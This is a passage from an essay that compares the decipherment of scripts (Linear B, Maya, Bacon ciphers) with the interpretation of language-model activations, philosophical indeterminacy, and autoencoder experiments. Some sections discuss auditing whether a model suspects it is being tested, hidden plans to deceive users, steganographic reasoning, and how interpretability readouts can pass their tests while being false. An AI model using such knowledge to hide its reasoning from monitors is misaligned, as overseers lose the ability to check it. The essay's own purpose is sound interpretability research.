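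Many attempts to decipher Linear B failed. Chadwick describes a scholar named Gordon who read the signs in whichever direction suited him and turned one tablet upside down, so that a drawing of a chariot frame became a vase pouring out liquid. Vladimir Georgiev, a Bulgarian linguist, thought the language was Greek mixed with an older one. When a word didn't make sense as Greek, he assigned it to the older language, so no tablet could count against his theory. Ernst Sittig, a German scholar, compared how often signs occurred in Linear B and in a later script from Cyprus. He considered his readings of 14 signs certain, but only three were right. His method was reasonable, but it wrongly assumed that the two languages were related.

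Scholars could learn a lot about Linear B before they could read it. It has about 89 signs that occur in groups, too many for an alphabet and far too few for a script with a sign for every word, so most of them had to stand for syllables. Other signs were pictures of men, horses or pots followed by numerals, so the tablets were evidently lists. A word next to the sum at the bottom of a list presumably meant "total". Emmett Bennett, who edited the Pylos tablets, worked out which differences between signs mattered and which were just handwriting.

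### Kober's endings and Ventris's grid

Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, showed in the 1940s that words in the language of Linear B changed their endings, as Latin words do. The word for "total" had one form in lists of men and another in lists of women. Kober also found sets of three related words, each with a short form and two variants one sign longer. Scholars now call these sets Kober's triplets.

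Nash (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Linear B*, uses Latin to explain why word endings are so helpful. A scribe who wrote Latin in syllables would spell "alumnus", "alumni" and "alumna" as a-lum-nus, a-lum-ni and a-lum-na. Only the last sign changes, and its *n* stays the same because it belongs to the stem. Someone who didn't know how any of these signs sounded could therefore infer that the three final signs share a consonant. Similarly, the final signs of "alumnus" and "emeritus" share a vowel because both words have the same masculine ending.

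Michael Ventris, an English architect, used such links to build a grid of signs. Signs in the same row shared a consonant and signs in the same column shared a vowel, though he did not yet know which consonants and vowels they were. He also used words that scribes spelled in two ways, since signs that replace each other probably sound alike. Here is part of his grid from February 1952, with the numbers that scholars use for the signs.

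| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 | Vowel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant 7 | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| Consonant 8 | 30 | 52 | 06 |
| Consonant 9 | 73 | 15 | 80 |

Nash counted 48 signs in the grid by then, of which only seven were wrong. Ventris still expected the language to be related to Etruscan, so he cannot have arranged the signs to produce Greek.

### From Amnisos to the tripod tablet

Ventris now needed the sounds of a few signs. In a syllabic script, a sign for a plain vowel occurs mostly at the beginning of words, because elsewhere a vowel usually follows a consonant and shares its sign. Sign 08 began a great many words, so he guessed that it was *a*. Sign 06 looked like the Cypriot sign for *na*, which would make consonant 8 an *n*. Another resemblance suggested that vowel 1 was *i*. Sign 30 was in the grid's row for *n* and column for *i*, so he could read it as *ni*.

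He guessed that Kober's triplets were the names of towns with the adjectives formed from them, like "Athens" and "Athenian". Homer mentions Amnisos, a harbour near Knossos, and in syllables its name would be something like *a-mi-ni-so*. Only one suitable word on the tablets had *a* as its first sign and *ni* as its third: 08-73-30-12. The grid already had 73 in the same column as 30, so 73 should end in *i*, as *mi* does, which left 12 as *so*.

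These values then applied wherever the signs appeared. In another common word, 70-52-12, sign 52 was in the row for *n* and the column for *o*, so it had to be *no*, and 12 was *so*. Sign 70 was also in the column for *o*, so the word was something like ?o-no-so, and ko-no-so would be Knossos. If the guess about Amnisos had been wrong, this second word would probably have come out as nonsense.

Greek began to appear when Ventris tried the values on ordinary words. Scholars had known since the 1920s, from the layout of lists of women, that two words meant "boy" and "girl". The grid gave ko-wo and ko-wa for these, which fit *korwos* and *korwa*, the early Greek forms that linguists had reconstructed. It also gave *qe* for sign 78, which Ventris had worked out meant "and" when attached to the end of a word. The Greek word *te* ("and") comes from an older form with a *kw* sound, like the Latin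 *-que*, so *qe* is the expected form in Greek that old, but Ventris hadn't recognized this and counted the mismatch with *te* against the theory.

Chadwick, a specialist in Greek dialects, heard Ventris announce his theory on the radio in July 1952 and borrowed a copy of the grid. Within four days he had listed 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris had not noted. He also suggested values for further signs and found that Ventris had independently reached some of the same values. This was good evidence, although Chadwick had started from Ventris's grid and would have inherited any basic mistake in it.

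Sceptics could still say that Ventris had adjusted his values to fit the tablets he knew. But Blegen had dug up more tablets at Pylos that summer, with a crust of lime over the writing, and museum staff did not finish cleaning them until the following year. In spring 1953 Blegen tried Ventris's values on one with drawings of pots.

| Drawing | Word beside it, in Ventris's values | Meaning in Greek |
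|---|---|---|
| Three-legged pot, with the numeral 2 | ti-ri-po-de | Tripods |
| Three-legged pot, with the numeral 1 | ti-ri-po | Tripod |
| Pot with four handles | qe-to-ro-we | Four-eared |
| Pot with three handles | ti-ri-jo-we | Three-eared |
| Pot with no handles | a-no-we | Without ears |

Blegen wrote to Ventris: "All this seems too good to be true. Is coincidence excluded?" Arthur Beattie, a classicist at Edinburgh, argued that coincidence was not excluded, because Ventris's spelling rules allowed each sign several pronunciations. The rules are loose enough that ka-ko, which scholars read as *khalkos*, "bronze", could also be *kakos*, "bad". Still, it would take a remarkable coincidence for them to produce the Greek for "three", "four" and "without" beside the right pots. Tracy (2018), in *The Acceptance of the Greek Solution for Linear B*, credits Blegen and Sterling Dow, a Harvard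 scholar, with significant roles in winning acceptance for the decipherment in North America.

Ventris worked out the structure of the script first, then the sounds and then most of the meanings, before Blegen tested the result on new material. Most of his rivals had gone straight for the sounds. Ventris built most of the grid before he had particular words in mind, which made it harder to adjust the grid to fit them. The few meanings he had early on, such as "boy" and "total", came from the layout of the tablets, so he could use them to check the sounds independently.

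### How much text a reading needs

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much text a codebreaker needs to rule out wrong readings. Suppose she has unlimited time, tries every key and keeps those that produce sensible English. Many keys remain when she has only a little text, but as she gets more, each wrong key eventually produces nonsense. The unicity distance is the length of text at which we should expect only one key to remain.

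Shannon illustrated this with a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. The hidden text began with "creas", from the middle of "increases". After three letters, four readings were fairly probable. After four letters there were two, the correct "crea" at 37% and "pern" (as in "supernatural") at 63%. A codebreaker who stopped there and chose the more probable reading would have been wrong. The fifth letter turned "pern" into "pernf" and ruled it out.

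For most ciphers,

unicity distance ≈ *H* / *D*

where *H* is the uncertainty about the key in bits and *D* is the redundancy of the language in bits per letter. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another throughout the message. There are 26! possible keys, so *H* is log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry 4.7 bits. In English, the surrounding text makes letters much easier to predict, so each carries only about 1.5 bits, and *D* is about 3.2. The unicity distance is therefore 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters.

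After *n* letters, the number of wrong keys that still produce sensible English is roughly 2^(88.4 − 3.2*n*).

| Letters of text | Wrong keys we should expect to survive |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | About 22 million |
| 28 | About 0.4 |
| 40 | About one in a trillion |

According to the textbook *Cryptography*, such estimates may be inaccurate for short texts. For instance, the first row counts two keys as different even if they differ only in letters that the text doesn't contain. But the formula agrees with experience. Shannon reported that 30 letters nearly always have a single solution, while 20 usually have several.

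Free choices increase the amount of text a codebreaker needs. If she can choose between two values for each letter as she goes along, she gains one bit of freedom per letter. That leaves 2.2 bits of redundancy per letter to rule out wrong keys, and the unicity distance rises to about 40 letters. With about nine options per letter, her freedom cancels out the redundancy, and no amount of text will single out one reading. For much the same reason, more tablets would not have helped Georgiev.

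Similar arithmetic shows how much Ventris gained from his grid. If a script has 60 signs, one for each combination of 12 consonants and 5 vowels, and any sign could have any value, there are 60! possible keys, or about 272 bits of uncertainty. With a correct grid, only the rows and columns need labels, which leaves 12! × 5! possibilities, or about 36 bits. Reading one word as a-mi-ni-so then labels three rows and two columns, leaving 9! × 3! possibilities, or about 21 bits. The real grid had gaps and errors, so Ventris gained less than this, but it still removed most of the uncertainty before he guessed any place names.

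Nobody can calculate a unicity distance for activations. The formula requires a limited set of keys, but there is no limit to the rules that could turn 8,192 numbers into a sentence. We would also need to know how redundant the hidden language is. Shannon's codebreaker knows the message is in English, so she can reject a key that produces "pernf". If an activation's content is not in any human language, we don't know what to reject. A verbaliser writes fluent English whether its description is right or wrong, so we can't use fluency to rule out a bad description.

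### The Friedmans' tests

In 1957 William and Elizebeth Friedman, two leading American codebreakers, examined the secret messages that people claimed to have found in Shakespeare's plays. Most of the messages supposedly revealed that Francis Bacon had written the plays. The Friedmans left the question of authorship open and asked whether the decipherer could apply the key without making free choices, and whether another person working independently would get the same text.

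Orville Ward Owen, a Detroit physician, pasted the works of Shakespeare, Bacon and others onto a thousand-foot strip of canvas wound around two large wheels. He turned the wheels and joined passages that appeared near certain key words. With so many passages to choose from, he could have put together almost any story.

Elizabeth Wells Gallup had a better method because she used a real cipher, which Bacon had invented. It replaces each letter of the secret message with a group of five *a*'s and *b*'s, so A is aaaaa and B is aaaab. The printer then sets an ordinary text in two slightly different typefaces, one for *a* and the other for *b*. A reader who can tell the typefaces apart has no free choices to make. But the type in Shakespeare's early editions was worn and irregular, so Gallup had to judge each letter by eye. If all five letters in a group are doubtful, the reader can turn them into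 any letter she likes. The Friedmans, who had worked on Gallup's project when they were young, found that other people could not independently get her messages from the same pages.

### Kircher's hieroglyphs and Thompson's Maya

Athanasius Kircher, a German Jesuit scholar in seventeenth-century Rome, thought that Egyptian hieroglyphs expressed ancient religious wisdom directly as ideas instead of spelling words. He translated a phrase that means "Osiris says" as a sentence about the treachery of Typhon, the throne of Isis, and Anubis guarding the moisture of nature. He had no fixed rule for getting so much content out of so few signs, so another reader could have produced a quite different translation.

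Kircher could have passed his test on new material without being able to translate hieroglyphs. Parts were missing from an obelisk that now stands in the Piazza Navona, and he filled the gaps with the signs he thought belonged there. When the missing pieces turned up, he reported that their signs were exactly as he had predicted. But the same inscriptions appeared on different sides of the obelisk, so he could fill a gap by recognising the pattern and copying from another side. The tripod tablet was a better test because the drawings gave Blegen separate evidence of what the words meant.

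A reader can also find a message where there is no writing. In 1930 the Swedish archaeologist Axel Persson published a reading of marks on the rim of a jar from Asine in Greece, and found in them the name of the god Poseidon. Ventris later examined the jar and concluded that the marks might be doodling, or an illiterate person's imitation of writing. Scholars still disagree about whether the signs of the Indus civilisation are writing.

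Eric Thompson, an English archaeologist who dominated Maya studies well into the 1960s, made the opposite mistake. He believed Maya signs stood mainly for ideas, and he resisted attempts to read them as sounds. Yet a partial key had existed since the sixteenth century, when Diego de Landa, a Spanish bishop in Yucatán, asked Maya informants to write the letters of the alphabet. The results made little sense as an alphabet, but in 1952 Yuri Knorozov, a Soviet linguist, proposed that the informants had written syllables that sounded like the Spanish names of the letters.

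Knorozov tried this on a Maya book with pictures. Two signs accompany a picture of a turkey, and Landa had recorded the first as *cu*. The Maya word for a turkey is *cutz*, so the second sign should be *tzu*, with its vowel silent. The same sign begins the word beside a picture of a dog, where the next sign is one of Landa's for *l*. Together they give *tzul*, a Maya word for a dog. As with Amnisos and Knossos, a value inferred from one word also gave a sensible reading of another.

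Thompson had some reason for doubt, because earlier phonetic readings had failed and Knorozov also got some signs wrong. But these errors did not show that the signs didn't represent sounds. Later research confirmed Knorozov's main claim that Maya scribes combined signs for syllables with signs for whole words. In the 1950s, the American archaeologist David Kelley was one of the few specialists who took Knorozov seriously. Thompson's influence helped delay the decipherment for years.

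Kircher and Thompson both underestimated how much of a script represents sound. A reader who thinks signs express ideas directly has no spelling to check a translation against. Without that check, Kircher read almost anything into the signs, while Thompson concluded that much of the writing did not spell out language at all.

Evans missed a clue in Linear B for a similar reason. A two-sign word stood beside a drawing of a small horse's head without a mane, and a comparison with the Cypriot script suggested that it read po-lo. The Greek for "foal" is *polos*. The reading was correct, but Evans rejected it because he was sure the language was not Greek. He was right not to conclude from only two signs that the tablets were in Greek, but he should have tried the same sound values on other words instead of dismissing the clue.

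### Applying the tests to activations

Each of these tests has a rough counterpart for activations.

| Test | Linear B | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Find structure before meaning | Kober and Ventris linked signs before they knew the sounds | Find which directions vary together before naming them |
| Have enough text for the freedom allowed | Thousands of tablets and fragments for about 89 signs | Use far more test cases than the translator has adjustable numbers |
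| Make no free choices | A sign keeps the same value on every tablet | Choose the method, layer and tokens before seeing the results |
| Get the same result from another reader | Chadwick independently reached some of the same values | Train another translator from a different starting model |
| Test the reading on new material | Blegen read the tripod tablet | Use planted ground truth that the translator has never seen |

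A truth probe leaves researchers few free choices in interpretation because, once trained, it applies the same formula to every statement. But many early probes failed on new material, such as statements with the word "not" added. Natural language autoencoders have a problem more like Kircher's, because a false description can still be good enough to rebuild the activation. In one experiment, auditors looked for a motive that researchers had trained into a model. This test was closer to the tripod tablet, because the auditors' findings could be checked against a known answer.

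Two verbalisers can meet the Friedmans' requirement of a second reader without their agreement being strong evidence. Both may have learned from Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, so they could also share Claude's mistakes. Agreement would be stronger evidence if verbalisers with different training data and starting models gave the same account of a suspicion or plan that the original text did not mention.

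The comparison with scripts has limits. The people who wrote the Linear B tablets had much the same concerns as others who keep accounts, so Ventris could expect to find towns, totals and children, and Blegen could recognise a drawing of a pot. Nobody wrote a model's activations for a reader, and they may not divide into anything like signs or words. Chadwick points out that a code is meant to baffle people, whereas an unknown script does so only by accident. Ordinary activations are like an unknown script in this respect, but steganographic text and the reasoning of a model that researchers have trained to use a cipher are more like codes.

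A translation can also leave out what we most want to know. Chadwick cites a tablet that lists 14 women at Pylos, slaves of the priestess "on account of sacred gold". Scholars can translate it but don't know what transaction it records. They can at least assume that the scribe believed there were 14 women, because people keep such lists to record facts. We can't similarly assume that an AI system believes it is being tested, even if a translator has correctly rendered one of its activations as "this is a test".

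In other ways activations are much easier to study. Ventris had to wait for Blegen to dig up new tablets, but researchers can give a model new text whenever they like and record every activation. They can also change an activation and see what happens, as when they swapped "spider" for "ant". Nobody could change a word on a tablet and see how its original readers at Pylos responded.

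## The case for withholding belief ascriptions

Two incompatible readings of a model's activations could both pass every test that decipherers have devised. Sceptics about belief ascription think this is likely. They argue that if incompatible accounts of what a system believes fit the evidence equally well, we have no good reason to pick one, and we should describe what the system does without saying what it believes.

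### Gavagai and rival manuals

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this argument about human languages in *Word and Object* (1960), and Davidson's work on interpretation grew out of it. In the book's "Gavagai" example, a linguist living among villagers translates the word as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still attached to the rabbit. Pointing can't settle which is meant, because nobody can point at a rabbit without pointing at some of its parts.

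The linguist could point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to show that "gavagai" means the whole animal. But to ask the question, she needs the villagers' phrase for "the same", which she learned by the same kind of guesswork. She could always keep a different translation of "gavagai" by changing how she translates that phrase.

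| Villagers' expression | Manual 1 | Manual 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gavagai | Rabbit | Undetached rabbit part |
| Is the same as | Is the same as | Belongs to the same animal as |
| White | White | Part of a white animal |

The last row deals with another objection. When a brown rabbit with one white foot goes by, the villagers deny that it is a white gavagai, although it has a white part. Under manual 2 they are right, since the foot is not part of a white animal.

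Quine concluded that linguists could write rival translation manuals that fit everything a language's speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. This indeterminacy is different from a lack of evidence. If someone burns a diary, we may never learn what was written in it, but there is still a fact about what was written.

The rabbit example threatens belief ascription less than it seems to, because Manuals 1 and 2 make the villagers' sentences true in exactly the same situations. Two people who used them to predict the villagers' behaviour would never disagree. An auditor should worry more about pairs of readings where one can be true while the other is false, such as "this is a test" and "this looks like the tests in my training data". Quine thought that whole sentences could also have rival translations that differ in this way, but he later acknowledged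 that the rabbit example does not show this.

In the 1980s, Lewis proposed a way to choose between manuals. He held that some properties are more natural than others, in that they mark real divisions in the world, and that a correct interpretation assigns the more natural ones if the other constraints permit. Rabbits are a more natural kind than undetached rabbit parts, so this favors manual 1. The proposal is plausible for rabbits but less helpful for the auditor, because being a test and looking like a test are both fairly ordinary properties, and because a network may sort the world in ways that no human language does.

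*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract, applies Quine's argument to thought logging, Chalmers's proposal for a running list of an AI system's attitudes. Suppose an agent's attitudes are whichever ones make best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. If several incompatible sets of attitudes do this equally well, there is no single correct list, and the log depends on choices its designers made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up this interpretive view of attitudes or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

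Davidson was not troubled by this kind of indeterminacy. He compared rival interpretations to temperature scales, since 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit record the same fact. The comparison seems right when one log mentions rabbits and another mentions rabbit parts, but it would not be right if only one of the logs contained a plan to deceive the user.

An interpreter might also fail to find any translation manual. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) points out that translation requires both sides to have the same contents available. Radical interpretation also requires something to interpret, such as beliefs and desires or rational action, and an AI system might have none of these. We may still be able to interpret such a system through its relations to us, because people build AI systems to satisfy their own desires. A verbaliser, which turns activations into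 text, would hide this kind of failure by producing fluent English.

### Inferring preferences without assuming rationality

Suppose an agent always picks A over B. At least three accounts of the agent predict this.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses | What it picks |
|---|---|---|
| A | It picks what it wants most | A |
| B | It picks what it wants least | A |
| Neither | It picks A out of fixed habit | A |

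*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general the problem is. It models an agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function gives a number for how much the agent wants each action in each situation. The planner, which contains all the agent's reasoning skill and biases, turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The pair fits an agent with policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

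Their theorem states that for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces *π*, which proves the theorem. More observation cannot help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

In the small example, the agent wants A, wants B or wants neither, and a planner assigns a choice of A or B to each of these three cases, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners. Whatever the agent wants, four of the eight planners pick A. If an observer starts by treating all 24 combinations of want and planner as equally likely and then sees the agent pick A, the observer should still give each of the three wants a probability of one third.

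The obvious remedy, preferring the simplest account (Occam's razor), does little to rule out degenerate accounts, which fit the agent perfectly but explain nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits the agent gives us the agent's policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into a degenerate pair. For example, the reward could be 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account, the agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does, including its mistakes.

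If the shortest pair that fits takes 10,000 bits and each extra instruction takes 50, three extra instructions produce this degenerate pair in at most 10,150 bits. A realistic account of a person would probably be much longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this rather than prove it. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to specify every such quirk and which choices count as mistakes.

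The conjecture seems less secure for a well-designed machine. "It wants to win and searches six moves ahead" may be close to the shortest account of a chess program, so simplicity might favour it over the degenerate pair. But simplicity would not rule out the reversed account, in which the program wants to lose and always picks the move it likes least. For any agent, the reversed account is about as short as the original, because reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only two minus signs.

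Some assumption about how wants lead to choices would restore an answer. A common one is noisy rationality, on which the agent usually picks the better option but sometimes slips:

probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

Here *u* is how much the agent wants each option, and *β* is a positive number that measures how reliably it acts on its wants. If the agent picks A over B 90% of the time, *β* times the difference in *u* between A and B must be ln 9, or about 2.2, so the agent prefers A. If *β* could be negative, the same choices would fit a preference for B equally well. The conclusion that the agent prefers A therefore depends on assuming that *β* is positive, and the agent's choices do not establish that assumption.

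Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions. They note that people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Lewis's constraints, which require Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, are assumptions of this sort. The theorem is therefore a good argument against inferring desires from behaviour alone, which Lewis never claimed was possible.

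One can also deny that the reversed account describes a different agent. If some internal number makes an agent avoid whatever it is attached to, most of us would call that number a measure of dislike. On this view, it is incoherent to say that an agent wants B and reliably works against it. The account based on habit is harder to dismiss this way, but an engineer may be able to test it by looking inside the agent. Finding that the agent scores each option and takes the highest would be evidence against a fixed habit.

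### Rival algorithms inside a network

The sceptic can make the same argument about the inside of a network. A network should continue the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One algorithm for this task notes whether the giver was named first or second and then outputs the other name. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers run it on this text but swap in part of the activation from a text in which the giver was named first. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi".

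To decide which part of the activation to swap, the researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the activation so that a few of its numbers hold the algorithm's variable. The map's score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Most researchers use linear maps that can only rotate or reflect the activation, but the definition of the test allows nonlinear maps too.

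Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty without such a limit. Given a network and any algorithm for the same task, some map achieves a perfect score. The proof makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can
- each input produces a different activation in every layer
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer
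- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task

Under these assumptions, each activation uniquely identifies its input. A complicated enough map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, by using the activation to compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap and then selecting an activation that makes the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues tested flexible maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million had learned the task with the names. Yet flexible maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and did so perfectly even when the models were untrained and had random weights. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, since they cannot do the task, so the practical problem is in one way worse than the proof alone establishes.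 In a simpler task about whether pairs of number lists match, flexible maps scored over 80% on an untrained network.

A natural reply is to restrict which maps are allowed, for example to linear ones. With linear maps, the score on the largest Pythia model rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only after full training, as it should in a genuine test. But there is evidence that networks encode some information in ways linear maps cannot capture, so a strict limit would miss it. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to set the limit. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even they may produce part of the result themselves.

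Testing on new material is a more promising reply. Sutter and colleagues had found a perfect map for an untrained network, but when they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. The perfect map had apparently learned facts about particular names. A researcher can also run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and discount any result that appears there too.

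The experiments also show that evidence from causal use is stronger when the method for finding an encoding was not trained to make interventions succeed. An alignment map is trained to make swaps succeed, so a successful swap shows little. The Jacobian lens is calculated from average rates of change and was not fitted to the results of swaps, so it could not have been tuned to produce the answer researchers hoped for when they used it to swap "spider" for "ant". The Othello-GPT probes were trained to report the contents of squares, not to make edits succeed, so the successful edits are also good evidence.

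### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations, and they avoided flexible maps. They trained one network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the left input is 1, then whether only the right one is, and output 1 if either check succeeds. These two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

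Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three units each. They looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that do the task alone, and found 85 that did it perfectly. They then found an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical steps that matched the activations, or 45,543 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that behaved as each algorithm required when activations were swapped. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

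As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different one for using one more unit.

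These networks give an interpreter very little evidence, because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise that the researchers added. Similarly, Shannon's codebreaker would not expect four letters to be enough to identify a key. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but it did not fall noticeably further after four functions. A language model uses the same weights for far more than four tasks, which may narrow the possible explanations a good deal, but nobody has shown that it narrows them to one.

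Méloux and colleagues also ask whether we need a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics seem to describe different things but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is convenient. If two accounts of a network predict the same behaviour and the same responses to every change we might make, an engineer can do the same. But an auditor usually has to predict what a model will do in untested situations, where explanations that agree on the tests so far may disagree.

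### An autoencoder that starts from false statements

An August 2026 experiment suggests how far a translation can go wrong while still passing its test. Researchers trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and changed only the guesses that Claude supplies for the warm start.

They first ran a normal version for comparison, using 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number Anthropic had used. Its reconstructions explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% for Anthropic's.

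Two control experiments tested whether an irrelevant opinion in Claude's guesses would survive training. In one, the researchers ended every guess with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbaliser learned to add this sentence to all its descriptions, but it vanished within the first 100 of roughly 780 reinforcement learning steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping to rebuild any of them.

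The other control was harder to remove. Claude worked a love of Carthage into each guess, such as by comparing the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". After 100 training steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end, 0.2% mentioned it, without any affection. This is reassuring because it shows that training can remove some of what Claude adds.

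For the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write false statements related to each passage. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. Some of what it wrote was still true, and it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. The researchers then had another Claude model, Opus 4.8, score each finished autoencoder's claims about 1,000 new passages. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the passage, because nobody could check whether it was true of the model's computation.

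| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from falsehoods reconstructed its inputs almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. For the normal one, 92.4% of claims were implausible, and training had made it worse. When the two described a passage about strength training that broke off at "exer", both got the general subject and the last token right but invented most of the details, and the one that started from falsehoods called the passage a description of a book.

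The researchers suggest two explanations. A few true details, especially the last token, may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. When they kept only the part of each guess that dealt with the end of the passage, that autoencoder still explained 0.67 of the variance. Alternatively, the false statements may follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to use. For example, if Claude tends to invent one sort of falsehood about sport and another about cookery, the reconstructor can use the falsehood to identify the subject.

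The researchers acknowledge that Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly dated and that they trained on little data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did much better. Of its claims, 64% of those about theme were plausible, compared with 28% about named things and 24% about details. Its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, which again suggests that the score is a poor guide to whether the claims are true.

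### Indeterminacy or a weak test

Quine's indeterminacy requires rival readings that fit all possible evidence, but the two Qwen autoencoders produced rival readings that fit one piece of evidence, the reconstruction score. Anyone who read the passage could see that it was not about a book. The experiment therefore shows that reconstruction is a weak test, not that there is no fact about what the activations represent.

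The result is still a problem for anyone looking for unspoken thoughts, because they often can't tell from the passage whether a model suspects a test, and they can't rely on the reconstruction score to find out. If the false statements do work as a code, the comparison with Quine is also closer than it first seems. The false-start text would carry correct information under a private key, much as manual 2 does, and would mislead only people who read it as ordinary English.

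Other tests of verbalisers have also been weak. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that these methods can succeed on the datasets of earlier studies without access to the internals of the model they are supposed to describe. If the answer can be inferred from the input, a verbaliser can pass by guessing well from the input alone.

A stronger test is to edit a description and watch how the model's behaviour changes, as Anthropic's researchers did with the rabbit rhyme. The essay *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* sensibly treats such results as causal evidence about particular examples, not as a complete account of the model's thought. It would be useful to try the same edits with an autoencoder that started from falsehoods. If editing its false claims changed the model's behaviour in the way their English meaning suggests, we should trust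 edits less. If only edits to true details had the expected effects, edits could help distinguish true details from false ones.

Together, these experiments support withholding many current belief ascriptions, because the tests used to justify them are too easy to pass. The experiments give much less support to the view that no test could be good enough.

### Outputs without communicative intentions

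Some philosophers doubt that a model's output has meaning even when it is in plain English. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have meaning only if their producer has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions.

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes it is the animal, but everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention settles what "bat" means here, even against the natural interpretation. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language. Any string of sounds could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and a speaker's intentions and beliefs connect her words to one of them. These intentions need not be conscious, as long as her thought about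 the animal explains why she says "bat".

They give several reasons why models lack even this undemanding kind of intention. Software splits text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning, and it gives "bat" the same numbers whether the word means the animal or the equipment. Similar networks can process protein sequences or brain scans, and a network has no indication of which kind of data it is processing. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so if it has any beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to occur together.

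The two kinds of "bat" share an encoding only at the input. Attention then brings in information from earlier words, so their activations can differ by the middle layers. In experiments with the Jacobian lens, swapping France for China changed a model's answers to several different questions. An internal state about the country therefore seems to explain what the model says, which is relevant to the undemanding definition of intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the state concerns only the word "France" and the words that appear with it, but the tokenising argument does not establish that.

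Other philosophers reject the first premise, that meaning requires such intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine a student, Lucy, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from a website that wrongly credits him with Gödel's theorem. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she picked up his name from people who used it for him. A model might pick up names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that picking up a name this way requires intending to use it as others do. If Lucy hears the name and gives it to her pet aardvark, she isn't talking about the mathematician when she uses it.

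Lederman and Mahowald compare a model's output to a photocopy of a book, which has a meaning although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, but say this is only because a copier preserves what an author wrote. They add that the model would have learned the same weights if the people who wrote the training text had meant something quite different by the same sentences. But a photocopier would also make the same marks whatever the author had meant, so that can't by itself make a text meaningless. The better objection to the comparison is that models write new sentences, which no author ever meant.

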